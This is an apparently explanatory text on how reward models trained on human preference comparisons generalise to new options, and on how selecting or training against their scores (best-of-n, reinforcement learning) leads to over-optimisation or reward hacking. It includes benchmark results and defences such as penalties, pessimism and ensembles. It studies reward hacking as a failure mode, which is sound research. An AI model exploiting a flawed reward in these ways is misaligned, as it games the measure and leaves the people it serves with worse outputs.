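Here D is the average squared difference between the numbers the two models compute internally for each token of a reply, and λ is 0.0001. The idea is that the pretrained features are broadly useful and that training on one narrow dataset distorts them. Anchoring added about 14% to the training time in one representative run. It doesn't always help. With Qwen models in place of Llama, it lowered the student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%. Anchoring also seems likely to preserve whatever values the model inherited from pretraining.

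A good score on another dataset can be misleading too. A Llama model trained on RAIL's original labels scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. Some test sets are easier than others, so it helps to compare each result with the score of a model trained on the target dataset.

A more basic weakness of cross-dataset tests is that several things change at once. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The prompts, the sources of the replies and the people or systems that labelled them also differ. A model could therefore extend one group's preferences perfectly and still score badly because the other group disagrees. To test the change in options alone, a developer needs the same people to judge both sets under the same instructions.

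A developer may be able to anticipate some of these failures. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes reward models fitted to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. Their accuracy depended on the size of the score gaps they had learned and on how well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons. Large gaps did not ensure accuracy when coverage was poor. This fits the earlier argument about cones, since we can infer little from people's answers about directions in which nobody compared options.

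An older model can supply missing labels for new options, but a model trained on those labels can end up less accurate than the older one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a small teacher model on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones for a larger student model. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Their remedy uses several teachers. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. Jeon and colleagues also tried this on preferences, with teachers trained on helpfulness and a student trained on harmlessness, and report a 33% improvement over the best alternative. However, GPT-4o judged those results, and weighting the teachers can't correct an error they all share.

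*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier testbed of 69 distribution shifts for reward models, shows that high accuracy after a large shift can easily give false reassurance. A model trained to judge answers to Python programming questions was 84% accurate on US history. The researchers then wrote examples to find out what it had learned. In a simplified version, the task is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and the prompt includes a note that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed on prompts of this kind, apparently because they favoured what a person tempted by the money might write.

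Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models generally gave higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability. Good answers about Python and history both tend to read naturally, so this cue works in both subjects. Even the better training methods performed close to chance or below it on six of the 15 hardest shifts. Later benchmarks have therefore focused on separating particular cues from quality, which often requires a much smaller change than switching from programming to history.

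### When length and formatting point the wrong way

RM-Bench, one of these benchmarks, contains pairs of replies in which one is correct or otherwise better. A language model rewrites each reply to produce three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Combining the styles gives nine versions of each pair. The better reply is more elaborate in the Easy versions, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the worse reply is more elaborate in the Hard ones.

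In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a public preference dataset and measured its accuracy on each group. Suppose a developer tests the same model on 1,000 pairs in which the better reply is usually the more elaborate one.

| Family of pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply is more elaborate | 600 | 87.6% | 526 |
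| Same style | 300 | 70.6% | 212 |
| Better reply is plainer | 100 | 42.4% | 42 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 78.0% | 780 |

The model ranks the last family worse than chance, despite an overall accuracy of 78%. The mix of pairs here is illustrative, and with equal numbers in each family the overall figure is 66.9%. The same-style pairs help explain why the last family's figure is so low. The model often recognises better content when the styles match, so the low figure reflects a style cue outweighing content rather than a general tendency to rank correct replies lower.

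The length cue comes from the data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the longer reply was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across public datasets, and reward models turned that mild tendency into a strong link between length and score. This can happen because a model that can't tell which content is better is right most often if it always chooses the longer reply. If the longer reply wins 60% of the time, always choosing it is right in 60% of cases, while choosing it 60% of the time is right in only 52%.

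To weaken the cue, Wang and colleagues estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard groups. They then calculated weights that should make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, and retrained it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy ones. The weights also worked for larger and smaller versions of the same model, which suggests they capture something about the data.

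In the 1,000-pair test, this repair would cut overall accuracy from 78.0% to about 70.6%, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would reject it. But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, so the gain on Hard pairs isn't evidence about cues that nobody has identified. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

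*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that overall scores can hide weak areas in published models too. Its 1,865 prompts are mostly unpublished questions from real users, and for most prompts the model has to pick the one good reply out of four. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. One of them, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 76.7% and scored 95.8% on safety, but only 37.2% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. That score is poor, but it is above the 25% expected from guessing among four replies, so it doesn't show a reversal.

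A reward model can be right to use surface features, because respondents may like detail or prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten models four extra features: a reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The best result rose from below 0.74 to 0.84 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so a model that had learned to reward refusals could do very well on them and badly on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

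### Rewriting options without changing their meaning

If two replies mean the same thing, a reward model should score them about equally. A developer can check this on replies nobody has judged, because the check doesn't require knowing which reply people prefer.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on versions of RewardBench rewritten in 28 ways. Some rewrites imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech turned into text. Others are deliberately awkward, such as one that adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one, without changing what either program does.

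All the models became less accurate. Awkward rewrites usually caused larger drops and often pushed accuracy below chance, but natural rewrites also caused large drops. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so the models had apparently relied partly on the box. Among the seven models that score replies directly, the one that did best on the original test was no longer the best on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

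Wu and colleagues then trained a model on paraphrases. They started from human ratings, had a language model paraphrase each reply x as x′, and minimised the average of

(r(x) − s)² + 10 × (r(x) − r(x′))²

where s is the human rating of x. The second part penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions.

| Test | Ordinary model, original pairs | Ordinary model, rewritten pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained model, rewritten pairs |
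|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases reduced the drop in every category and helped with other kinds of rewriting. But it lowered accuracy on the original pairs, and in the safety category the ordinary model remained more accurate even on the rewritten pairs.

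Consistency is necessary for a faithful extension but far from sufficient. A model that scores wasp advice only by the number of steps would pass every paraphrase test and still rank reply D first, even if the respondents would hate it. The paraphrases can also be faulty. If an automatic paraphrase drops a warning, the model's score should change.

### New languages and new people

Translation is a larger rewrite. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports how well reward models trained on English preference data worked on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their accuracy ranged from 57% to 68%, compared with 51% to 60% for the underlying language model without that training. The English training made no difference on science questions in Korean, but it raised accuracy from 51% to 68% on simple explanations in Chinese.

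The translations may cause part of the weakness. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that scores were unreliable when replies were first translated into English, possibly because translation distorted the replies. Newer models do better, at least on translated benchmarks. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two recent models beat the earlier baselines on M-RewardBench, which covers 23 languages other than English.

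These tests change the language but keep the original labels. A model that scored 100% on the Thai version would match the original respondents' preferences, which Thai speakers might not share.

One way to test reward models on new people's preferences is to put those preferences in the prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four replies to each of 1,097 questions in clearly different styles, then write a prompt to suit each reply. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal reply, while one for something to read to teenagers at a safety workshop suits a casual reply. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs and picked the right reply out of four about 49% of the time.

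One model in this test scored only 43.8% on pairs, but ties may explain the low score. The model rated each reply separately, and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, so a model that often gives two replies the same rating can score below 50% without preferring the wrong one. A developer should count ties before concluding that a low score shows a reversal.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests individual users' preferences more directly. No model scored above 76% in any of its three subject areas, and larger models weren't reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter version of one reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three. Models given no information about the user still beat chance, probably because personal tastes partly overlap with general ones.

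Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ask whether a model can read a few of a new person's answers and predict the rest without retraining. They study a simple transformer that summarises n answers as

m = (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ) / n

where d is the change in features from one option to the other, and z is 1 if the person accepts the change and −1 if they refuse it. The model then predicts a new answer by applying a fixed set of weights to m. Sun and colleagues prove that for some people the predicted probabilities stay wrong however many answers the model reads.

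Suppose a new respondent's weights are 3 per step and 1 per warning, and every question changes both counts by one, in the same or in opposite directions. After many answers, m is about (0.86, 0.10), a ratio of more than 8 to 1, although the true ratio is 3 to 1. If training has taught the model to treat the two features alike, it predicts that this person would refuse to give up one step to get four more warnings, even though they would gain a point from the trade.

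Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone can't support this kind of adaptation, and they propose recording response times, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. That conclusion seems too broad. This person accepts gains in both features 98% of the time and accepts trading a warning for a step 88% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough of their answers would recover the weights of 3 and 1. The comparisons therefore contain the information, and the proof shows a limit of one simple network design.

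### Scoring every possible short answer

Held-out families and rewrites test only options that somebody thought to include. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by scoring every token in ten reward models' vocabularies as an answer to questions about the greatest, best and worst thing ever. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and Llama 3's has about 128,000.

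Exhaustive scoring showed that the scores for "best" and "worst" weren't opposites, since many words did badly on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" did well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, this effect remained statistically significant in two of the ten models when the question was about the best thing, five when it was about the greatest and eight when it was about the worst. The effect resembles the preference for unsurprising text that Clymer and colleagues found two years earlier.

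But a list of scores can't show which ones are wrong, so Christian and colleagues compared the models with votes from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The data included about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and the users, and 0.55 between two models. If there are no ties, two rankings with correlation τ agree on a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs, so on average a model agreed with the users on roughly 65% of pairs and with another model on about 78%.

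The models therefore differ from the users' ranking in some of the same ways, and comparing several models wouldn't reveal these differences. Users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. They ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the models put it around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful replies may have taught the models to mark down any mention of certain groups, which would be a harmful reliance on a surface cue.

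The comparison is rough. Visitors chose to take part, saw pictures and could ask for more context, while the models got only a phrase. Single words are also unusual replies, and a model that scores them strangely might still score whole paragraphs sensibly.

### How common measured reversals are

A reward model's average accuracy rarely falls below chance when a developer moves the model from one ordinary dataset to another on the same subject. The lowest of the 144 cross-dataset figures in Le and colleagues' main accuracy results is 53.0%. Accuracy on translated pairs was also low but above 50%. Accuracy normally seems to drift towards chance when the new options differ in many ways at once and no single cue dominates.

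Cue-following appears when an easily detected cue accompanied preferred options in training but no longer does. Accuracy falls if the cue becomes irrelevant, and tends to drop below chance when the cue points the opposite way, as with plain but correct replies on RM-Bench or misleading comments on computer programs. Researchers built those tests to separate the cue from quality, so the results show that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in use. A similar conflict could arise naturally, for instance if a developer trained a model on helpfulness data, where longer replies usually win, and then used it to choose between refusals.

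A reward model with average accuracy above 50% can still reverse the majority's preference on many pairs. The anchored student was 61.2% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. If each recorded answer there had an 80% chance of matching what most respondents would say, independently of the model's errors, the model would agree with the majority on about 69% of pairs and disagree on about 31%.

That estimate needs an assumption because many preference datasets record only one answer per pair. Counting reversals directly requires several respondents per pair, as in the deliberation data that Nasipuri and colleagues used. Their reversal rate of 2.24% for unanimous preferences comes from pairs used in the fitting, so it may be too low for novel options.

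### Whose judgements the labels record

A test can only show how well a reward model agrees with the people or programs that produced the labels. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used computer programs to check whether replies followed precise instructions. To label replies as factually accurate or not, they required two language models to agree. In mathematics, they assigned provisional labels by majority vote among generated answers, then checked each label by hand. For safety, they combined written rubrics with human checks and tried to avoid cases on which users might disagree.

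These methods make sense for questions of correctness. Whether a reply avoids the letter "u" doesn't depend on anyone's values, and Malik and colleagues chose such tests partly because preferences are subjective. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes another benchmark, JudgeBench, as focused on factual and logical correctness. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model represents what a population wants. *UXBench Pro* (2026) makes the same criticism of current benchmarks generally, and adds that pairwise accuracy only weakly predicts how useful a reward model is in practice.

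Preference datasets may contain few human opinions. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so a reward model that transfers well to UltraFeedback has learned to predict another AI system's judgments. In RMGAP, language models wrote the prompts and replies and did most of the quality control, and people inspected a random 20% of the questions. The Anthropic and HelpSteer3 labels come from human annotators, but these annotators worked under particular instructions and were not a random sample of the public.

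An undergraduate who checked samples from seven of the GENIES datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset about which online comment had received more votes. The high average shows that most of the questions had fairly clear answers, but a broader group might still answer differently on questions where people's values differ.

If 90% of a population prefers one reply and 10% prefers the other, a model that always predicts the majority's choice is wrong about 10% of people. On a test with one randomly chosen respondent per pair, its errors would look like noise. Developers who recorded who gave each answer can check whether the errors are concentrated in particular people or groups by calculating accuracy separately for each, without collecting new votes.

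## Choosing the highest-scoring option

Developers mostly use reward models to pick the best option, and a model that ranks ordinary replies well can still pick badly. The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n replies to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when n is 64, the chosen reply falls in the top 1% of the reward model's scores about half the time. Tests on unselected pairs contain very few replies from that top 1%.

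The winner is also likely to be overrated. Suppose the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a reply's score is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the expected quality of a reply with score s:

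expected quality = s / (1 + σ²)

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected quality is 2.51 / √(1 + σ²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Pairs ranked correctly | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.9 | 0.8 |

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the last row, the score overstates the winner's quality by about seven points. Errors like these make the developer too optimistic, but choosing the winner still beats choosing at random, and a longer list helps further. With σ = 1, the highest-scoring of 10,000 replies has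 an expected quality of 2.7.

### Why unfamiliar options win too often

A reward model's errors are probably larger for replies unlike any that respondents compared, and this changes the result considerably. Suppose 90 of the 100 replies are familiar, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with an error of standard deviation 3. The unfamiliar replies are just as good on average, but their scores are much more spread out, so one of them gets the highest score about 87% of the time. The expected quality of the highest-scoring reply is about 0.8, compared with 2.2 if the developer had discarded the unfamiliar replies.

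The result can be even worse if the errors are largest for poor replies. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can then do worse than random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Larger errors make extreme scores far more likely, and at high enough scores this outweighs any difference in average quality. In one of their simulations, quality fell as n grew even though the scores ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

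### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x as x grows. Very large values are rare in such a distribution but still likely enough to matter.

For example, suppose σ = 1 again, but one reply in 1,000 contains something the model scores wrongly, such as an odd string of symbols. This adds between 100 and 10,000 points to the reply's score, whatever its quality. If the list contains any such replies, the one with the largest bonus is chosen, and its expected quality is about zero.

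| Replies to choose from | Winner's quality, ordinary errors only | Winner's quality, with the rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The large errors barely affect an ordinary test, lowering accuracy on random pairs from 75% to 74.95%. They cause no visible harm when there are ten replies to choose from, but they eliminate the entire gain when there are 10,000.

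Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a much lighter tail, then the average quality of options scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently light tail, as a normal distribution does, average quality keeps rising. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the error's tail shrinks exponentially and average quality levels off.

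The evidence on real reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues had a Llama chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. The scores don't show whether the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't.

### The 2022 experiment

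Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true quality of replies changes as a developer selects more strongly for high scores. Asking people to judge replies at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

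They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of replies and the original one. For best-of-n this is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.6 for n = 100 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

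The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement fades. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 replies, with a gain of 1.25. After that, the small model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still fit.

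Larger reward models and more comparisons both produced higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

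Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to distribution shift. For example, if a model has learned to reward length, the highest-scoring answers may be far too long.

The experiment probably understates over-optimisation in one respect. The gold model gave perfectly consistent labels and was the same kind of system as the models learning from it. Any gap between the gold model and what people want would add to the over-optimisation, and the experiment couldn't measure it.

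### What newer work has found

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly as √(log M).

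That is very slow growth. If the curve continues, going from 300,000 comparisons to 1.2 billion would bring only as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, and it would replace the 1.2 billion with 150 million. Either way, a developer can't expect to solve the problem just by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

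Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise. In their theory, the best possible gain is proportional to

√(min(K, log(pM)))

up to constants, where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The developer should therefore let K grow in step with log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, log(pM) is 5.7, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 800 replies. Nobody knows p in practice, so this is more useful as a rule about growth than as a way to choose n. The theory also assumes that every reply's quality is independent of every other's, which means comparisons carry no information about replies outside them. It's somewhat surprising that the predicted curve fits so well in an experiment where every tested reply was new to the reward model.

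For current models, choosing from more replies usually does no harm over the range that developers have tested. Gui and colleagues examined 13 published reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the replies in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average reply. All six exceptions were in Python programming. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two programs, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. For three other reward models, choosing at random was better than any amount of selection by score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered accuracy by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. The Starling result is a reason not to rely on the shape of the score distribution, which had looked harmless when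 Kwa and colleagues examined a Starling model of the same size.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues also fits these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Over-optimisation is unsurprising here because a language model trained this way still contains an implicit reward model. The ratio of a reply's probability after training to its probability before training acts as its score, and the method extends that score to new replies from the same limited comparisons.

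### Penalising distance from the original model

In reinforcement learning, the standard defence is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The developer maximises

average score − KL / t

where a larger t means a weaker penalty. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(t × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

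Under this formula, small errors in the scores can become large errors in behaviour. In the earlier example of blunt replies and sources, the pooled model scored a reply that everyone preferred 0.21 points below another. Training would raise the odds of the worse reply by only 23% with t = 1, but would multiply them by about 67 with t = 20.

The measured benefit of the penalty is modest. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

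The KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that a reply from the original model scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The developer could raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The average score would rise by about 1.5 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million would give the same gain at a divergence of 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the high scores are errors, these policies are no better than the original model. The penalty wouldn't rule them out, though training might not find them.

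### How well the comparisons cover the chosen replies

A better measure of distance follows from asking how large a reward model's errors could be on the replies the developer ends up choosing. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on replies from the original language model. Developers usually collect comparisons on replies like these, so ε may well be small. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a coverage coefficient C, which is the average, over the replies that the new policy writes, of

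(probability under the new policy) / (probability under the original model)

If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If the new policy always gives a reply that the original model would give one time in 100, C is 100. A standard inequality then limits the average error on the new policy's replies:

average error ≤ ε√C

For best-of-n, C is about n/2 for any reward model. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the test error ε is 0.01, which is excellent. The average error on the winning reply is then at most 0.07 for the best of 100, but the limit rises to 0.71 for the best of 10,000, which guarantees very little.

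A better proof could not remove this limit entirely. A reward model has ε = 0.01 if it is perfect on all but one reply in 10,000 and gives that one a score of 1 when it deserves 0. With 10,000 replies to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one is misjudged in this way. Huang and colleagues prove that for best-of-n, the loss in quality can grow in proportion to ε√n (ignoring logarithmic factors). They also prove that no selection method can always avoid a loss of ε√C/4 compared with a policy whose coverage coefficient is C. Low test error is therefore enough only if the chosen policy stays close to the replies on which the developer measured that error.

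KL divergence can be low even when coverage fails. Suppose a policy copies the original model 99% of the time and otherwise gives a reply that the original model would produce once in 100 million attempts. Its KL divergence is only 0.13, because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. C, which averages the ratio itself, is about 10,000.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose a chi-squared penalty, which is based on C. With this penalty, a reply's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas with the KL penalty it rises exponentially. They prove that with the right penalty strength, their method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and that the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Best-of-n can't always match this guarantee, even with the ideal n. On school mathematics questions, their method's accuracy levelled off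 as n increased, while the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell. The drawback is that the penalty applies equally to every reply the original model would rarely write, including excellent ones.

### Lowering uncertain scores

A developer can also penalise individual replies whose scores are uncertain, an approach known as pessimism. In the example with 90 familiar replies and 10 unfamiliar ones, a reply's expected quality is its score multiplied by 0.8 if it is familiar and by 0.1 if it is unfamiliar. Choosing the reply with the highest expected quality raises the winner's expected quality from about 0.8 to slightly over 2.2. But a real reward model's scores don't come with estimates of how large each error is likely to be.

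Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty from how unusual a reply is. They train a small network to predict the features that the reward model computes internally for ordinary replies. The network predicts badly for replies unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 replies per question. They trained the small network only on replies to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but also tested the method on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains other kinds of reasoning.

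| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: n = 512 | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: peak | BIG-Bench Hard: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also helped on the other two tests. On both unfamiliar tests, however, picking the most typical reply and ignoring the reward model's scores worked better than combining typicality with the scores (last row). Pessimism may therefore have helped partly because the reward model was poor, and it could help less with a good one.

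These questions also have correct answers, and a typical reply to them is often a safe choice. When people's preferences are at stake, pessimism ranks an option lower because it is unlike the options people have judged, even if they would love it. That policy may be right for wasps' nests, but it would be odd for a system meant to find new compromises between people who disagree.

Ensembles offer another estimate of uncertainty. The developer trains several reward models and averages their scores or, more cautiously, takes the lowest. Averaging cancels only the errors on which the models differ. In the example with σ = 3, the best of 100 had an expected quality of 0.8. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors of that size would raise the expected quality to 1.5. If the models shared half of the error variance, it would rise to only 1.0 with five models and 1.1 with an unlimited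 number.

Models can share errors because they learn from the same comparisons, use the same features or start from the same pretrained model. An ensemble is most useful when the comparisons don't determine how some options should be scored. For example, reward models that start from different weights give wasp reply D different scores, so the developer can tell that D's score is unreliable. In the example of blunt replies and sources, every model would end up with the same weights, so all of them would rank everyone's favourite reply last.

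Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models did better than single models, particularly when the members came from different pretraining runs. But some failures remained because every member made similar mistakes.

### Limiting how hard to select

The easiest defence is to choose from fewer replies. For each of their 65 combinations, Gui and colleagues checked whether replies to half of the prompts were correct, used the results to decide whether to cap the number of replies, and measured the effect on the other half. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always choosing the highest-scoring of 32 replies. Nearly all the benefit came from the six programming cases where high scores were misleading, which gained an average of 9.2 points.

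Soft best-of-n keeps the full list but sometimes picks a reply other than the highest-scoring one. It chooses each reply with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. A version based on ranks gained 9.2 points in the same six cases, about as much as the cap. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a moderate setting improved modestly on always taking the top score, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success.

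Both methods need some trustworthy judgements to set n or λ. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for this relies on a theorem that the winner's true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The theorem appears to need an extra condition. Suppose quality is 1 for replies between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The winner's average quality is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 50 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove a safer result, that the winner's quality can't change direction more often than quality itself does from the lowest scores to the highest.

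A developer who has judged 32 replies per prompt also can't tell what would happen with 1,000. In the example with rare large errors, the first ten replies showed no sign of the later collapse.

### Training on the failures

In adversarial training, the developer looks for replies that score highly but that people dislike, adds comparisons in which those replies lose, and refits the reward model. For example, if the model scores advice about wasps only by its number of steps, a search for high scores will soon produce a reply with 50 steps and no warnings. If respondents prefer a shorter reply with warnings, that comparison adds the missing evidence about how people weigh warnings against the number of steps.

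This is easy with two features and much harder with thousands. Yu and colleagues argue that collecting examples of good replies is fairly straightforward, but that nobody could list every way of exploiting a reward model. A newer reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since two small reward models released in 2025 showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K as the older model in Yu and colleagues' main tests.

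The search also has to find failures that selection would reach. When Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly, the best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text from the Llama model. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 to the KL divergence, for a gain of about 0.02 in the average score. Lowering that sequence's score would hardly change which replies are selected. The highest-scoring replies that the system does produce are a better place to look, although someone then has to ask people to judge them.

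## Checking with respondents and deciding when to ask again

A reward model's ranking of novel options predicts what people would prefer, so a developer can check it by asking people to vote. The options should come from the replies the system actually gives, since those are the ones that affect people. For each sampled prompt, the developer pairs the chosen reply with another candidate, records the share of people the model predicts will prefer the chosen reply, and then asks respondents which they prefer. Comparing the chosen reply with a randomly drawn candidate tests whether selection by score helps at all, and comparing it with the runner-up tests whether the model can distinguish between good replies.

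The voters should include both new respondents from the same population and returning ones, whose earlier answers trained the model. If the returning respondents agree with the model's choices and the new ones don't, the model has probably learned the tastes of an unrepresentative group. If both groups reject its choices, either the model has extended the recorded preferences badly or people's views have changed. To help distinguish these two explanations, returning respondents should also repeat some of their old comparisons.

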